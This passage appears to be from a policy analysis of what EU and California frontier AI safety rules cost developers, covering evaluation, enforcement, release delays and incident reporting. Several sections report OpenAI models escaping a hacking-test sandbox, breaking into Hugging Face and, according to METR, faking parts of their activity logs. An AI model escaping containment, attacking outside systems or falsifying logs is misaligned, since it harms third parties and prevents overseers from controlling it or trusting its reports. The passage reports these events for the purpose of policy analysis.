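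| Evaluation | Extensive tests at some companies | Minimum standards for testers' time, skills and computing |
| Safeguards | Filters and refusal training | Very little at first |
| Security | Perhaps SL3 at the leading companies | A stated goal and evidence that the company meets it |
| Model report | Public system cards | Confidential evidence, sample outputs and regular updates |
| Outside evaluation | Selected testers, sometimes for only a few days | Independent tests for every systemic risk |
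| Incident reports | Required in California since January 2026 | More categories of harm and an analysis of the causes |

Manipulation is one of the clearest additions under the EU rules. None of OpenAI's 18 tests of dangerous capabilities for GPT-5.6 covered manipulation of large populations, so the company would need other evidence for this risk. Manipulation may be expensive to test well, because the most direct method is to measure a model's effect on many people.

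Outside evaluation probably adds more. Leading developers already give some outside testers early access, so a study of published documents will find precedents for it. But those testers sometimes have only a few days, and most specialise in one or two risks. At the rate calculated from UK AISI's budget, a month's work by a separate team of ten for each of the four compulsory risks would cost about $2.9 million per model, if the developer had to pay.

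The added security work depends on how secure a company actually is now. A company that already operates at SL3 mainly has to document its defences and test them regularly, while one below that level may have to hire many more specialists and rebuild how it controls access to the weights.

The gap between the Code and existing practice has also narrowed since CSET wrote in July 2025. California has required large developers to publish frameworks since January 2026, so the EU rules no longer account for the whole cost of writing one. In *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, Daws (2026) reported that OpenAI had explained how its existing safety work fits the Code. OpenAI has an interest in showing that it complies, but that explanation would have been much harder to give if the Code had required an entirely new programme.

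For a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, most of the added cost is therefore likely to come from outside evaluation, work on risks it has neglected, and preparing evidence for the AI Office. A developer with a minimal safety framework and few tests would have to pay for nearly everything in the table.

### The simplification law and enforcement

The companies that asked for a pause got part of what they wanted. On 29 June 2026, the Council of the EU gave final approval to a law that simplifies the AI Act, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law postponed the main rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2027. The duties for general-purpose models, including those for systemic risk, kept their original timetable, according to the National Law Review.

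Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office alone now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions for uses such as law enforcement and border control (CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*). A developer that sells a chatbot based on its own model should therefore deal with fewer national regulators. This may save some legal work, but it doesn't remove any evaluation or security duty.

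Enforcement of the EU rules for general-purpose AI began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. It can also have a model withdrawn from the market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information.

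The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, had found the office very cooperative before August. In its requests, the office now assumes that companies have used the past year to prepare their documents. If answering takes as much time as the official US estimate allows for a year of similar reports, it costs about $73,000. A company that first has to create the evidence will pay far more.

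Political pressure may make enforcement stricter. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

The office has limited staff for this. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. That is about one person for each of the 33 models Epoch AI counted above the threshold in mid-2025. The experts behind the chapter had wanted 100 people in the office's safety unit. With so few staff, the office will probably have to rely heavily on companies' own reports, and a developer that does the minimum may spend much less than the chapter's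 text implies.

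## What developers did once the rules applied

By December 2026, the EU's safety duties had applied for 16 months and California's for 11. If these duties made frontier models too expensive to build or sell, some signs should have appeared by then, such as companies releasing models late in Europe, leaving California or cancelling training runs.

### Release delays in Europe

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* is the best evidence on late releases. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, 11 per cent of these releases came late or not at all to the EU, and 7 per cent to the UK. GovAI used public sources to judge the most likely cause of each of these 68 cases, and tentatively attributed 56 to regulation. Nine had other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing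 languages.

Data protection law was the main regulatory cause of delayed releases in Europe, especially where companies had trained models on personal data. In June, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* that GovAI had found no strong evidence that the AI Act delayed any release. However, GovAI's study covers only ten months after the duties for general-purpose models began, and it ends before the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026.

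From January to May 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or the UK. If the old EU rate of 11 per cent still applied, the chance of seeing no delays would be about 3 per cent if they had released 30 models in that time, and 31 per cent if they had released ten. GovAI suggests that the companies have become better at compliance and that regulators have clarified how data protection law applies to language models.

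The UK is a useful comparison because its data protection law resembles the EU's but it has no AI Act. If the Act had kept models out of the EU in early 2026, the EU should have fallen behind the UK, but it did not. However, this comparison can't detect a delay that affects every market. If a company tests a model for three extra weeks to satisfy the Code of Practice and then launches it everywhere on the same day, GovAI's method records no delay.

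Meta had the highest rate, with about 26 per cent of its releases late or missing in the EU. In 2024, a year before the duties for general-purpose models began, Meta said it would keep a Llama model that handles images and video out of the EU "due to the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", as quoted in Aussiedlerbote's *Meta Is Keeping Its Next Big AI Update Out of the EU*. Companies that want lighter rules have a reason to announce such decisions, so GovAI probably didn't miss many.

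Developers release some models only to selected organisations in any market, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos in April 2026. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that by May the EU was pressing Anthropic for access, while OpenAI offered the Commission its own latest model. Anthropic had restricted Mythos in the United States too, so the episode is weak evidence against the EU rules. American export controls caused the clearest withdrawal from Europe in 2026, that of Claude Fable 5.

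### California, training runs and model counts

None of the SB 53 coverage cited here reports that a developer left California or cancelled a training run because of the law. OpenAI, which warned in 2024 that SB 1047 would drive engineers out of the state, is still headquartered in San Francisco. It released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, GPT-5.5 in April, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Meanwhile, compute spending was growing about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic.

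A cancelled training run is much harder to detect than a move, because companies rarely announce their runs in advance. A count of models above the legal thresholds could help, but the available figures don't allow a before-and-after comparison. Epoch AI's count of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP dates from mid-2025, just before the EU duties began, and the figures for later years are forecasts.

### Frameworks and alleged violations

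SB 53 lets developers decide what goes into their safety frameworks, so the frameworks vary. Bullock calls xAI's "barebones", while OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, is more specific. It commits OpenAI to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Each tier requires certain safeguards.

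In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The company had published assessments under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, which, according to the Midas Project, has no category for loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law. It said the newer document explains how its existing practices meet particular legal requirements.

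The cost of correcting this depends on what OpenAI did internally. If it assigned the tiers but didn't publish them, adding them to its reports would take a few hours. If it never assessed some of the dangers, it may have saved the cost of testing for them, which would be much larger.

The Midas Project made an earlier allegation in February, about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated that model a "high" cybersecurity risk, and the watchdog argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required special safeguards against deception and sabotage. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI has no definitive test of this ability, so it had relied on indirect tests and concluded that the model lacked it. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports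 that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

These are allegations, and even if a court upheld three of them, the maximum fine would be $3 million, or 0.006 per cent of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026. Enforcement is also difficult. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Developers have stayed in business under SB 53, which therefore shows that they can afford what they actually do, but that may be less than the law requires.

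Developers can also reduce what the law requires of them by rewriting their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's latest safety index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger levels, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53 allows such changes if the developer publishes them within 30 days.

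*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, treats how much detail a framework needs as an open question more than a year after the law passed. California could still require more detail, in which case developers may have to redo documents they have already published.

Hiring would measure effort more directly. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* links to a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI. A researcher could use it to count advertisements for compliance and evaluation staff before and after a law took effect. But one employee may work on California's law, the EU rules and tests the company would have run anyway, so the count would be an upper limit on the hiring caused by any one law.

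### Incident reports

Nobody outside the state government knows how many incidents developers have reported in California. The Office of Emergency Services has until 1 January 2027 to publish its first anonymised summary, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026).

The best available test of the reporting duty is OpenAI's accident in the summer of 2026, when its models escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face. Mission Local reports that about 700 AI agents joined the attack. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the emergency office said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

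*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains how this could be so. California, New York and Illinois define four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test meant to provoke that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

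KQED reads the law as excluding tests like OpenAI's. Arnold and Llerena say the exclusion arguably doesn't apply, because OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills and didn't intend them to attack a real company. They consider the catastrophe condition the hardest to meet. When they wrote in July, it was also unclear whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. The nonprofit METR later found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which strengthens the case for deception but doesn't settle whether there was a catastrophic risk.

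Reporting costs little because the threshold is so high. The earlier paperwork budget included $458,000 a year for a full-time employee to handle incidents, yet a company whose models hacked another business apparently owed California no report. A company still needs lawyers to decide whether an incident qualifies, and that may take longer than writing the short report.

In response to the accident, California's attorney general also announced an investigation of OpenAI, and a coalition of 15 states demanded information from the company, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI also paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company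 said that better security for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

This is unusually direct evidence that safety work can slow a frontier developer down. But SB 53 prescribes no particular security controls, so most of the expense probably isn't an incremental cost of the law. OpenAI gave no dollar figure or number of weeks.

### Changes of position

Industry groups fought New York's RAISE Act in June 2025 with much the same arguments they had used against SB 1047. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, called the bill "an eviction notice" for the state's AI start-ups, despite its $100 million compute threshold, according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. The largest developers' positions changed more over the following year:

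| Date | Company | Position |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Anthropic | Its cofounder Jack Clark criticises the RAISE bill's definitions and sees a risk to smaller companies |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | Asks Governor Newsom for fewer state requirements |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | Endorses SB 53 |
| 2 June 2026 | OpenAI | Proposes to write the three state laws into federal law and override state rules |
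| 10 June 2026 | Anthropic | Proposes federal testing with a power to block releases |
| 21 August 2026 | OpenAI | Asks California to add monitoring and stronger security to SB 53 |

The simplest explanation is that the existing duties cost these companies very little. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it asked for future rules to require more detail about tests and safeguards than the bill did. OpenAI's June proposal included annual independent audits and a mandatory federal test before release, neither of which California requires. A company struggling to afford SB 53 would be unlikely to volunteer for more. But publishing a proposal costs almost nothing, and Congress may never adopt it.

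OpenAI may also want to avoid stricter or conflicting rules. It calls its plan "reverse federalism", in which states develop a common approach, Congress adopts it, and the states then lose the power to regulate the same risks. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that Congress could override the state laws years before the federal tests and auditors exist. Developers would have fewer duties in the meantime.

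Even a developer that pays very little to comply now could rationally accept all of today's paperwork in exchange for federal preemption of state laws. Suppose a stricter state law would cost the developer $100 million a year and has a 10 per cent chance of passing. Removing that risk is worth $10 million a year, more than the $8 million that paperwork and an audit cost at the highest estimates.

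A less flattering explanation is that large developers want to burden their competitors. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's August proposals would push costs onto smaller developers and could create a regulatory "moat". Kimura's company might gain from stricter rules, but OpenAI had made a similar argument in its 2025 letter: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot".

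If the proposed monitoring cost $50 million a year, it would equal 0.1 per cent of OpenAI's planned compute spending, but nearly 10 per cent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold in California's SB 53. A legal requirement might add very little to OpenAI's costs, because it has already strengthened its own controls after the hack. Any competitive advantage this gave OpenAI would mainly be over mid-sized rivals, since companies below the threshold are exempt from most of SB 53.

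Anthropic's argument for a "level playing field" fits both the first and third explanations. Like Bores, the company said that without a common rule, competition could push developers to cut back their safety work. A common rule also makes a less careful competitor spend more.

All three motives are consistent with low costs for the company that supports the law, but they don't show that costs are low for anyone else.

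### Why this doesn't measure the laws' effect

To estimate how much a law changed development, a researcher would normally compare two groups of companies:

effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

A is the average spending of companies the law covers, B is the average for similar companies it doesn't cover, and the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for before and after the law. The second bracket removes changes that would have happened without the law. Frontier AI has no good group B, because the leading developers nearly all want customers in California and Europe, and the companies below the thresholds are much smaller. The UK can be used to compare release dates but not development spending, because a company usually trains each model only once, for all markets.

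Without a comparison group, rapid growth can hide a real effect of the rules. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). Demand was growing so fast that companies had strong reasons to buy more computing power regardless of the law.

If compute spending grows fourfold a year and a law reduces it by a fraction x, the company reaches any given level of spending later by:

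delay in years = ln(1 / (1 − x)) / ln 4

A 1 per cent reduction delays the company by less than three days, and a 10 per cent reduction by about four weeks. At Anthropic's current rate, 10 per cent is $4 billion a year, but an outsider reading quarterly accounts could easily mistake a loss of that size for the effect of a late chip delivery.

The laws in force are also the ones that gave companies the least reason to leave. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compares state bills up to June 2026 and finds that the strictest failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice passed. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell 2025) attributes the weakening of SB 53 to industry lobbying. According to ARI, Newsom said that the law "does a little, not enough".

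California's rules are changing too. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules that revive parts of SB 1047 (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). He also signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent safety assessments (Manteca Bulletin, *Newsom signs McNerney’s bill to assess potential AI safety risks*). A company planning a training run now has to consider both current rules and those it expects in 2027, so its decision can't be attributed to SB 53 alone.

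A more promising test would look for models trained with slightly less compute than a legal threshold. If the duties are a serious burden, we would expect some developers to stop at around 9×10^25 FLOP to stay below the American limit. The test would also cover smaller companies, for which the cost ratio is highest, whereas most of the evidence so far comes from four or five very rich ones. But it needs accurate compute figures, and Epoch called its estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative. Estimates that uncertain can't distinguish a model trained with 9×10^25 FLOP from one trained with 1.1×10^26.
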